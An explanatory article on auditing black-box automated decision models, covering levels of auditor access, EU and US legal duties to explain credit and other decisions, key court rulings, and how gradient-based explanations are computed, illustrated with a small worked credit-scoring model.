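# Auditing deployed black-box models under explanation requirements: what local explanations can and cannot show

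## Automated decisions, explanations and levels of access

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use statistical models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, what a policy costs, which job applications a recruiter reads and whom a welfare office investigates. Laws in Europe and elsewhere give the people affected some claim to an explanation of such decisions. The usual technical answer is a local explanation, which describes why the model gave one output for one person. An audit examines more broadly whether the whole system behaves lawfully, or as its operator claims. Regulators, researchers and journalists who attempt an audit often cannot look inside the model, and may have little evidence beyond the decisions and explanations that reach the public.

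### A decision model, and a small example

A decision model takes a description of a person and returns a number, called the score. The description consists of often dozens or hundreds of features, such as age, income or past missed payments. The organisation sets a threshold to turn the score into a label, such as approve or refuse. In machine learning, a training program fits the scoring formula to past cases whose outcomes the organisation already knows, so nobody writes the formula by hand.

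Three yes/no features are enough for a credit model that one can work through on paper. Let a = 1 if the applicant has a steady income, b = 1 if she has no missed payments, and c = 1 if she lives in postcode A; otherwise each is 0. Then

score = 0.1 + 0.3a + 0.2b + 0.2ac

and the lender approves at 0.5 or more. In the population each feature is independently "yes" half the time, so the eight possible kinds of applicant are equally common.

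| Steady income (a) | No missed payments (b) | Postcode A (c) | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | approve |

The product ac equals 1 only when a and c both equal 1, so living in postcode A adds 0.2 to an applicant's score only if she has a steady income. An applicant who has a steady income and missed payments and lives outside postcode A (a = 1, b = 0, c = 0) scores 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and the lender refuses her. She would have scored 0.6 with a clean payment record, or with the same missed payments and an address in postcode A.

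### Black boxes and readable models

Many models in use are black boxes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) applies the term both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to proprietary functions. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, 2018) makes the same distinction between models that people cannot understand and models that someone keeps secret.

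Secrecy and complexity do not always go together in practice. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret. It uses more than 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts re-arrest equally well, so any complexity hidden by the secrecy seems to add no accuracy. Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, by contrast, remained complex after the city eventually disclosed it to journalists. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes a model that feeds 315 inputs into 500 decision trees, each a branching series of up to nine questions, then adds up the trees' results and rescales the total to a risk score between 0 and 1. A large language model that customers can reach only through its maker's interface is a black box in both senses, since it is secret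 and complex.

The new score of SCHUFA, the German credit agency, is at the readable end of the range. SCHUFA awards points on twelve criteria and adds them up to a score between 100 and 999. According to PwC Legal, the previous method used about 250 data points, and under the new one a consumer with no payment disruptions starts with 264 points. Rudin calls models of this sort interpretable because their builders constrain the form so that people can follow the calculation, which then serves as the explanation. She also argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features, contrary to the common belief that readable models are less accurate.

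A person can understand how a score was calculated and still reject it. In a report on the new score, the German consumer federation vzbv (2026) quotes a man whose rating fell to "good" although he could find no adverse change in his finances. He called the drop neither transparent nor justified. A published points table might make the drop transparent, but explaining the arithmetic cannot justify the number of points each criterion carries.

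### Local and global explanations

A global explanation describes the whole model. The formula and the table are both global explanations of the small credit model. Nothing comparable exists for 500 stacked trees. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) points out that there is no general way to summarise everything a black-box model does. Explanation methods for such models are therefore usually local, which means they explain one prediction at a time. They are also post-hoc, which means that someone runs them after building the model and without changing it. Much of their appeal to organisations is that a local post-hoc explanation does not limit how complex the model may be or require its owner to publish it.

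Such explanations come in several forms. A feature attribution gives each input feature a signed number for its contribution to the output. For the refused applicant, it might give her steady income a positive number for raising the score and her missed payments a negative number for lowering it. A counterfactual explanation describes a changed version of the input that would have received a different decision, such as the same applicant with a clean payment record. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) uses a more general form, which pairs a region around the person with a simple rule meant to reproduce the model's decisions inside it. An example is "The lender refuses applicants from outside postcode A who have missed payments." Its region covers two rows of the table, a quarter of the population, and the rule holds in both. An explanation is faithful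 if it matches what the model does throughout the region it covers.

None of this shows whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. Rudin notes that "explanation" in this literature refers to how a model works, not how the world works, so an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model that is wrong about the applicant.

### Provider, recipient and auditor

The provider is the organisation that runs the model and issues its decisions and explanations. It may have had help building the model, as Rotterdam did from the consultancy Accenture. The recipient is the person whom a decision is about and who receives the explanation. An auditor is anyone outside the provider who examines the system, whether a regulator, a researcher, a journalist or a group of recipients who pool what they have been sent.

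Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that develops a tool for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want explanations to show where the tool goes wrong. A bank and a customer it has turned down may want different things from an explanation. The customer may want to contest the refusal as discriminatory, and the bank, foreseeing this, gains nothing by helping her make that argument.

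In the small credit model, either a clean payment record or an address in postcode A would have been enough to reverse the refusal. A lender that expects a complaint about postcodes has a reason to mention only the payment record. Its letter would be true, but the applicant could not tell from it that the address mattered too.

Providers also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, list trade secrets, the privacy of the people in the data and the security of the system. Some statutes explicitly protect these interests. For example, California's Consumer Privacy Act states that its provisions on risk assessment do not require a business to disclose trade secrets. An auditor hired by the provider can agree the scope of the work by contract, but third parties have no such contract. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025),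 in *Access Denied*, observe that organisations under audit grant access to data mainly on their own terms, regardless of what the research needs.

### Levels of access

The literature usually classifies access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings, and white-box access covers everything, including the model's parameters. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the model's owner typically has white-box access, a company that deploys someone else's model has grey-box access to its logs and settings, and an outside regulator has black-box access.

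These labels are used inconsistently, though. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) notes that some people call access to logits, the raw numbers a model produces before converting them to probabilities, white-box access, even though logits disclose no parameters. Specifying what the auditor receives is safer than relying on the label.

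An auditor with access only to recorded decisions can examine existing inputs and outputs but cannot submit new inputs. New York City's Local Law 144 sets up audits of this kind. It forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's rules, as Cen and Alur describe them, direct the auditor to historical data from the tool's use. They allow invented test cases only when there are too few records for a statistically significant result. An outsider may get even less information. Zaccour and colleagues distinguish between individual records with the model's outputs, individual records without them, and aggregate statistics alone.

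Records from the small credit model would show that the lender approved half the applicants from postcode A and a quarter of the rest. Because the three features are independent in that population, the gap must come from the model's use of postcode. In a real city, where income and address are correlated, the gap might come from income instead. With only records, the auditor cannot check by resubmitting the same application with a different address.

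**Queries that return labels.** At this level of access, the auditor can choose the inputs but sees only the resulting labels. Pitsiorlas and colleagues describe an outside auditor of a credit-approval system who submits applicant profiles and observes only the decisions. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) provides a working example, a CV filter run on GPT-4.1-nano, a commercial language model. Each CV goes in through the model maker's interface, and the filter passes or fails it.

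In the credit model, four pairs of applicants differ only in postcode, and the label changes only for the pair with a steady income and missed payments. An auditor who tested only the other pairs would see no sign that postcode mattered. Eight queries would recover the whole table, but testing every combination is impractical for a model with many inputs. If each of Rotterdam's 315 inputs were a yes/no question, the number of possible combinations would have 95 digits.

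**Queries that return scores.** When queries return scores, the postcode effect appears in two of the four pairs, because the auditor can now see the rise from 0.6 to 0.8 among applicants whom the lender approves anyway. In *Testing software for non-discrimination*, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025) used numerical outputs to audit an Italian car-insurance comparison site. They submitted 7,680 queries for invented drivers and compared the prices quoted to pairs who differed in a single attribute. At the median, the cheapest quote for a driver born in Morocco was €125 higher than for an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. When they repeated identical queries as a control, the quotes agreed to within €5 in 98% of cases. The site had not invited the audit and blocked automated collection, so the researchers entered part of the data by hand and dropped some of the values they had meant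 to test.

Access to a model's scores can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, but the size of the reduction depends on the case. Pitsiorlas and colleagues simulated audits of models that predict whether a person earns over $50,000, testing whether the rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by more than five percentage points. For a model with a gap of 17 points, the auditor needed on average 191 queries with labels, 94 with scores and 77 with logits. For a model with a gap of nine points, closer to the limit, the auditor needed 2,349, 2,157 and 708. When the test covered only people who did earn over $50,000, scores and logits did not consistently reduce the number of queries. The score-based tests also compare average scores, which can differ between groups even when the rates of positive predictions do not.

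**Queries that also return explanations.** The British government's online passport service told users whether their photo was good enough and, if not, what was wrong with it. *UK passport photo checker shows bias against dark-skinned women* (BBC, 2020) reports a test of the service on 1,130 photos of politicians, all of which met the official standards. The checker rated 22% of the photos of dark-skinned women as poor, compared with 14% for light-skinned women and 9% for light-skinned men. One student reported that it had faulted five different photos of her for an open mouth when her mouth was closed. The explanation was wrong about her face, but it may still have correctly identified which check the photos failed, and users had no way to find out.

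Truthful explanations can greatly shorten an auditor's work. *XAudit* (2022) models an auditor who receives a label and an explanation for every query, and proves that a single query can sometimes suffice when the explanations are counterfactual. An auditor may instead have explanations for decisions they did not choose, as when recipients compare their decision letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study this second setting, which they consider the most realistic in many practical situations.

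With **full access**, the auditor can read the model's parameters and run it without limit. Cen and Alur compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, and having its parameters to also being able to inspect every component. In the credit model, the auditor could read the term 0.2ac directly.

Outsiders rarely get this much access. Braun and colleagues, working for the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, spent nearly two years sending freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam handed over its trained model. The city refused to release the training data, then accidentally disclosed real records in the source code of a web page of charts. With the model and these records, the journalists could make two copies of the data, set everyone in one to male and everyone in the other to female, and compare the scores person by person.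 They could not establish whether flagged women or flagged men had committed fraud more often, because the city withheld those outcomes on privacy grounds.

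## What the law requires to be explained

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the main source of duties to explain automated decisions in the European Union. Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides how to use personal data, and the data subject is the person the data describe. Two newer EU laws add duties for consumer credit and certain uses of AI. Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit.

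| Duty | Who owes it | What triggers it | What they must say |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The controller | Obtaining personal data for use in solely automated decisions | That it makes such decisions, the logic involved, and the likely consequences |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller | A request from the person | The same, which the EU's Court of Justice reads as including an explanation of the result |
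| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | A request, if automated processing played a part in the credit check | How the lender assessed the person, and how the processing affected the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | A request, after a significant decision that relied on a listed high-risk AI system | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
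| US Regulation B | The lender | Refusing credit, or certain other adverse actions | The specific principal reasons |

None of these provisions lets the recipient run the model. How much she can check depends largely on what courts require the provider to hand over, and to whom.

### The wording of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 does not mention an explanation.

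The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71 of the GDPR, which lists among the safeguards a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals form the preamble to an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no duty on its own.

Articles 13 to 15 instead require the controller to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision, along with the decision's significance and "envisaged consequences". Under Articles 13 and 14, the controller must provide this information without being asked, around the time it obtains the data and usually before it makes a decision. Under Article 15, a person can request it later, including after an adverse decision.

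The three articles use the same words, which allowed two readings. Under the narrow reading, the lender with the small credit model could send everybody the same notice, saying that it considers income, missed payments and address, and approves applicants who score at least 0.5. Under the wide reading, the applicant who scored 0.4 could also ask why the lender refused her.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

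Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the debate in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They predicted that the GDPR would in effect allow people to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They suggested that an explanation should at least show how the input features relate to the predictions, so that people could tell, for example, which features matter most or whether the model is less likely to recommend loans for minority applicants.

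Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They pointed out that before a decision is made, only the general workings of the system can be explained, so Articles 13 and 14, which apply at that stage, cannot require an explanation of the specific decision. Because Article 15 repeats their wording, including the forward-looking "envisaged consequences", they read it the same way. They also relied on the drafting history, in which the European Parliament proposed a right to explanation in the binding text but the final version kept it only in the recital. They concluded that the regulation gives people only a limited right to be informed.

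Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the information must be meaningful to the data subject, who is rarely an engineer, and must help her use her other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also doubted that general and specific explanations can be separated so neatly. If a model is deterministic, a complete description of the system and one person's data are enough to derive that person's decision. In the small credit model, the formula and three yes/no answers produce the refused applicant's 0.4. A complete description of Rotterdam's 500 decision trees also exists, but nobody could follow it, so whoever writes the explanation has to choose what to include. A right to meaningful information therefore also raises the question of how much the provider may leave out.

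### The Court of Justice's answer

The EU's Court of Justice first had to decide who owes the information. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, December 2023), a bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the weights as a trade secret and maintained that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding about a contract. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the bank cannot explain a score it has bought and the credit agency claims to have decided nothing.

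That judgment left open what an explanation must contain. An administrative court in Vienna had already referred questions on this point, and it maintained them after the SCHUFA ruling. The Court of Justice answered them in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency later gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency explained only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

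An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already complied. The administrative court then asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. His list included

- the personal data that the agency had processed,
- the mathematical formula,
- the value that CK received for each factor, and
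- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

So that CK could check all this, the expert added a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice found that Article 15(1)(h) gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of its result. Its main argument was that the right's purpose is to let people effectively contest a decision, as Article 22 entitles them to, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons for it. Goodman and Flaxman had predicted this outcome, though the Court's reasoning is closest to that of Selbst and Powles. Wachter and her colleagues were right that the recital could not establish the right by itself. The Court instead based the right on Article 15 and used the recital to interpret that article.

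The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data the controller used. It must be concise and intelligible, and the model's complexity does not excuse the controller from giving one. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation meets the standard. The expert's list was therefore too demanding for a lay reader and, as a bare formula, insufficient.

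**Varying the personal data.** For profiling of the kind in CK's case, the Court suggested that the Vienna court might find it sufficient to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment prescribes no technical method. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), presents such information as an option rather than a requirement, with the wording that it "could in particular be appropriate".

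The judgment does not specify which data the provider should vary or how many variations to report. The lender in the small credit model could mention the payment record, leave out the postcode and argue that it had followed the Court's suggestion. The applicant could answer that the lender had also used her postcode, so the explanation should cover it. If a model had hundreds of features, no readable letter could list every variation, and a national court would have to decide whether the lender's selection was adequate.

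**Trade secrets.** Austrian law at the time generally denied access to personal data if access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion because the interests must be weighed case by case. A controller that believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the allegedly protected information to the competent data protection authority or court. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the data subject may see, but the result should not be a refusal to provide any information.

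An authority or judge may therefore see material that the recipient never does. This closed procedure does more to protect secrets than to ensure that the explanation is accurate. The Vienna court had asked whether an authority could use it to verify that the explanation was correct, but the Court's answer addressed only the weighing of interests.

**Checking the explanation.** The Vienna court also asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can determine that it is accurate, warning that otherwise every controller could provide incorrect information. The Court of Justice did not adopt this test. A false explanation breaches the GDPR, because the explanation must describe what the controller "actually applied", but the judgment does not require the controller to supply the comparison scores that the expert had wanted. CK can check her own personal data through the general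 right of access, and can demand an explanation of why the agency's favourable score differed from the profile behind the refusal. She had noticed the problem only because the score and the profile contradicted each other. If the agency had sent her a consistent but invented account, she could not have detected this from the explanation alone.

### The German SCHUFA judgments

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, applied these European rulings to four claims against SCHUFA. The agency won all four appeals, and the cases (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25) now return to the Higher Regional Court in Dresden for a new hearing. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the full judgments that the court's reasons are less favourable to SCHUFA than the result.

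The leading case shows how little a table of figures can explain. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a list of every score for him that it had given its customers in the previous year, with ratings for groups of data such as past payment problems and the length of his credit history. According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), the scores were meant to give the probability that he would meet his obligations, yet they ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries by the same bank, and the letter did not explain why. A court in Chemnitz dismissed his request for an explanation, but a court in Dresden then ordered SCHUFA to tell him, among other things, how it weighted the criteria that most influenced his score.

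The Federal Court held that the Dresden court was wrong to treat it as irrelevant whether the scores had actually harmed the claimant. Calculating the score is an automated decision, but the right to an explanation also requires a significant effect on the person. For a credit score, this means that a third party relied decisively on it when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. This condition matters most for the "base score" that SCHUFA calculates for consumers' own information. SCHUFA says it never sends this score to third parties, and the Dresden court must now determine whether that is true. If it is, nobody has a right under Article 15(1)(h) to learn how SCHUFA calculates the base score.

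A refused customer can rarely prove what happened inside a bank, so the Federal Court made the remaining condition easier to satisfy. The claimant must show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an adverse decision about a contract followed in close connection with it. A court will then presume that the decision rested on the score, unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. The Federal Court expressly rejected the stricter standards of six higher regional courts. It also rejected the argument based on banks' statutory duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight they give the score in practice.

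Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this the "lightning and thunder rule" and welcomes it, but objects that people who simply want to know how SCHUFA assesses them now have no right to an explanation until they have been refused a loan or a flat. This is a strong policy objection. The timing also affects auditing, because a group that pools its explanations will consist of people who have suffered an adverse decision. The Federal Court did have some legal support, since the Court of Justice had tied its own ruling to decisions within Article 22. The GDPR's wording is a little more generous, as it requires meaningful information "at least in those cases".

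Once the conditions are met, the duty is substantial. SCHUFA's letter had rated each type of data on a scale from "++" to "–", and the Federal Court found that insufficient. SCHUFA must explain its criteria for these ratings and how it weighs the types of data against each other. It must also address obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores. The Federal Court followed the Court of Justice and did not require SCHUFA to disclose a complex formula or each step of the calculation. SCHUFA could not avoid the duty by claiming in general terms that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, because even a genuine secret must be weighed against the recipient's interests.

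The Dresden court had also ordered SCHUFA to explain how meaningful the man's score was. The Federal Court considered this wording too vague, and found in any case that the GDPR gives no right to information about the scientific soundness of a scoring model. An agency can therefore explain a score in full without showing that the score predicts repayment.

Section 37a, a new provision on scoring, has been part of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act since 20 November 2026. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a position paper by the German data protection authorities, classifies it as a further exception to the ban on solely automated decisions. A company that uses the exception still needs a separate legal basis for processing the data. The exception should not weaken the right to an explanation, because according to Pfitzer,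 the Federal Court held that this right does not depend on whether the automated decision was lawful.

### The fine on Uber

Regulators can enforce the same articles without waiting for an individual to sue. The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber €824,990,000 over the automatic deactivation of drivers' accounts. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French authority through a human rights organisation, and it passed to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary published in October 2026 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), describes two separate violations between 2018 and 2022.

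Uber temporarily deactivated accounts automatically when it suspected fraud or when customers' reviews were too low, and permanently deactivated the accounts of drivers whose reviews stayed low. The Dutch authority ruled that this violated the ban in Article 22. A better explanation would not have fixed the violation, because the ban applies to how the company makes decisions.

The other finding is that Uber did not tell drivers enough about its automated decision-making to satisfy Article 13. That article covers the general notice a controller must give when it collects data, not the answer it owes an individual driver under Article 15. The fine is therefore weak evidence of what a regulator would accept as an explanation of one deactivation. The EDPB reports a single sum for both violations. Uber has stopped the practices. It has also appealed, so a court may still change either finding.

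### Consumer credit and the AI Act

The GDPR's most useful rights for people who receive a decision apply only when no human is meaningfully involved in making it. If a loan officer considers the score alongside other evidence and can genuinely depart from it, the bank's decision may fall outside Article 22. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, closes much of that gap by covering any creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data, whether or not a person makes the final decision.

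If a consumer asks, the lender must give her a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She may also express her own point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. The directive covers most consumer loans but not home mortgages, and each member state must write it into national law.

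If a bank refuses a consumer credit because of a score it bought from a credit agency, she may therefore be able to ask for an explanation from both the agency, under the GDPR, and the bank, under the directive. She is better off than before the SCHUFA ruling, but the bank's explanation can be no better than the information the agency gives it. The bank also carries out any review she requests, so independent checking is still left to a court or a national authority.

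Article 86 of the AI Act extends beyond credit, to areas such as recruitment, public benefits and the pricing of life and health insurance. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system owes her this explanation. The Act calls this organisation the "deployer" and the system's developer the "provider". An employer that buys a CV filter therefore owes the explanation, although the developer may be the only one who understands the filter.

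The duty in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the person the same right, so for a credit refusal it may add little to the GDPR and the directive. It also does not cover systems for detecting financial fraud, because the Annex III entry on creditworthiness excludes them. Unlike the GDPR, however, Article 86 does not require full automation, so it can cover a decision in which a human weighs an AI recommendation against other evidence.

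The Act, as passed in 2024, set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments began as a European Commission proposal in November 2025 to postpone the rules for classifying Annex III systems, and the main obligations attached to them, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not postpone Article 86. Providers can therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until the classification rules apply, while recipients can answer that Article 86 still applies from its original date.

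### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to notify her of the refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. They must either give the reasons in that notice or tell her that she can ask for them. The duty applies whether a loan officer, a points table or a neural network made the decision.

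The statement has to give the principal reasons. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. Under the regulation's official commentary, the lender may not omit a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. An American explanation can therefore be a short list, whereas a European one has to describe the logic of the decision.

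For credit scoring, the commentary describes how to choose the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing score, and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. It may instead use the average among all applicants, or another method that gives substantially similar results.

The choice of comparison group can matter even in the small credit model. Suppose the lender credits the 0.2ac term to postcode. Applicants just above the pass mark scored 0.6. Half of them have postcode A but missed payments, and half have a clean record but another postcode, so on average they have 0.1 points for payments and 0.1 for postcode. The refused applicant has none for either, so missed payments and postcode tie as reasons. Among all applicants, the average is also 0.1 for payments but only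 0.05 for postcode, because only a quarter of them earn the 0.2ac term, so missed payments rank first. Both calculations describe the model correctly, but a lender that reported only the top reason would have to mention postcode under the first and could leave it out under the second.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders may not use a model that leaves them unable to give specific reasons. It also noted that lenders relying on post-hoc explanation methods must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. In 2023 it warned lenders against ticking the closest reason on its sample form when that was not the actual reason.

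Such guidance has been less stable than the rule it interprets, and in May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. Lenders' basic duty to give reasons does not depend on any circular, because it comes from the statute and the regulation. Neither the statute nor the regulation gives applicants a way to test those reasons. Lenders must keep application records and copies of their notices for 25 months, which lets a regulator compare the two later.

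### Whether the law produced the methods

People often describe local explanation methods as a response to these laws, which is largely correct for counterfactual explanations. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed them in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which mentions the GDPR in its subtitle. Two of the three had just argued that the GDPR contained no right to explanation, and they offered counterfactuals as explanations companies could provide anyway, without disclosing how their models worked. The explanations were meant to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or see what to change to get a better result.

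The technical idea was older. In 2014 David Martens and Foster Provost published a method that finds a minimal set of words whose removal would change how a model classifies a document. One application was to explain why a classifier had flagged a web page as unsuitable for advertising, which was a commercial problem and not a legal requirement.

The two best-known feature attribution methods were developed for purposes other than legal compliance. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin released LIME in February 2016, two months before the EU adopted the GDPR, to help people decide whether to trust a model. In one experiment, they deliberately trained a poor image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and most participants noticed the problem once they saw the explanations. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 to unify several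 existing attribution methods, using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. They wanted to explain predictions so that people could trust, understand and improve models. Lenders and software companies later adapted such methods to produce the reasons that Regulation B requires.

American credit law arguably produced an attribution method of its own. The commentary's method compares an applicant with an average applicant and calculates a number for how much each factor contributed to that applicant's result. Lenders used it long before LIME and SHAP existed. It was designed for points tables, in which each factor contributes separately. Factors' contributions are harder to separate in complex models, so lenders turned to methods that researchers had developed for other purposes.

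The methods still do not provide exactly what the law requires. The German judgments require SCHUFA to explain how it weighs types of data against each other, which is a fact about its scoring system. A feature attribution gives each feature's contribution to one person's score, and these contributions can differ between applicants even when the system stays the same.

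## How local explanations are computed and what access they need

Gradients, LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations recur in the literature on local explanations. Each method starts with a model f, which returns a score, and a description x of one person. For the applicant whom the lender refused, x is a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 (a steady income, missed payments, an address outside postcode A) and f(x) = 0.4. Most methods then examine how the model behaves on other inputs. They choose those inputs differently, so they need different amounts of access to the model and its data.

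### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of the score at x is a list with one number per feature. Each number, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the score changes when feature i increases slightly and the other features stay the same. Training a neural network already involves calculating gradients with respect to its parameters, so a provider can compute this gradient quickly.

In the credit model, this means treating the yes/no features as if they could take values in between. The three derivatives are

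- 0.3 + 0.2c for income,
- 0.2 for payments, and
- 0.2a for postcode.

For the refused applicant, the sensitivities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, which do not add up to her score. A common way to turn them into attributions is to multiply each by the feature's value. This gives 0.3 for income and 0 for b and c, because both features are 0 for her.

Gradients can also miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only reason that the output is not 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

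IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The baseline represents the absence of information, such as a black image for an image classifier. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property the three researchers call completeness. With a baseline of 0, x correctly receives an attribution of 1 for the flat function above. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average of the gradients at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues used 20 to 300 gradient calculations, which is enough to come within 5% of the exact value, according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019).

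The result depends heavily on the baseline, as three possible choices for the refused applicant show.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Missed payments | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every feature | 0.1 | +0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for every feature | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 for every feature (the population average) | 0.4 | +0.175 | −0.10 | −0.075 |

Each attribution in the last row is the feature's change multiplied by its average gradient along the line from the average to the applicant. Income rises from 0.5 to 1, while c falls from 0.5 to 0 and so averages 0.25. Income's average gradient is therefore 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.35, and its attribution is 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175. Payments fall by 0.5 at a constant gradient of 0.2, which gives −0.10. Postcode also falls by 0.5, while a averages 0.75, which gives −0.5 × 0.2 × 0.75 = −0.075.

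Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is close to zero. In the credit model, that baseline is the first row, where the explanation for a refusal mentions only the applicant's steady income, the one thing in her favour. A baseline that works well for recognising objects in photos can therefore be a poor choice for credit. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* describes how to choose a baseline as an open research question.

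Both versions require the model's parameters, or at least an interface that returns gradients. They also require a score rather than a label, because a label stays constant until the score crosses the threshold, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere. Decision trees have the same problem even with scores, because their output changes only in steps, so gradients would be uninformative for Rotterdam's 500 trees. If a model is smooth and its interface returns scores with enough decimal places, an outsider can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time slightly, which takes d + 1 queries for d features.

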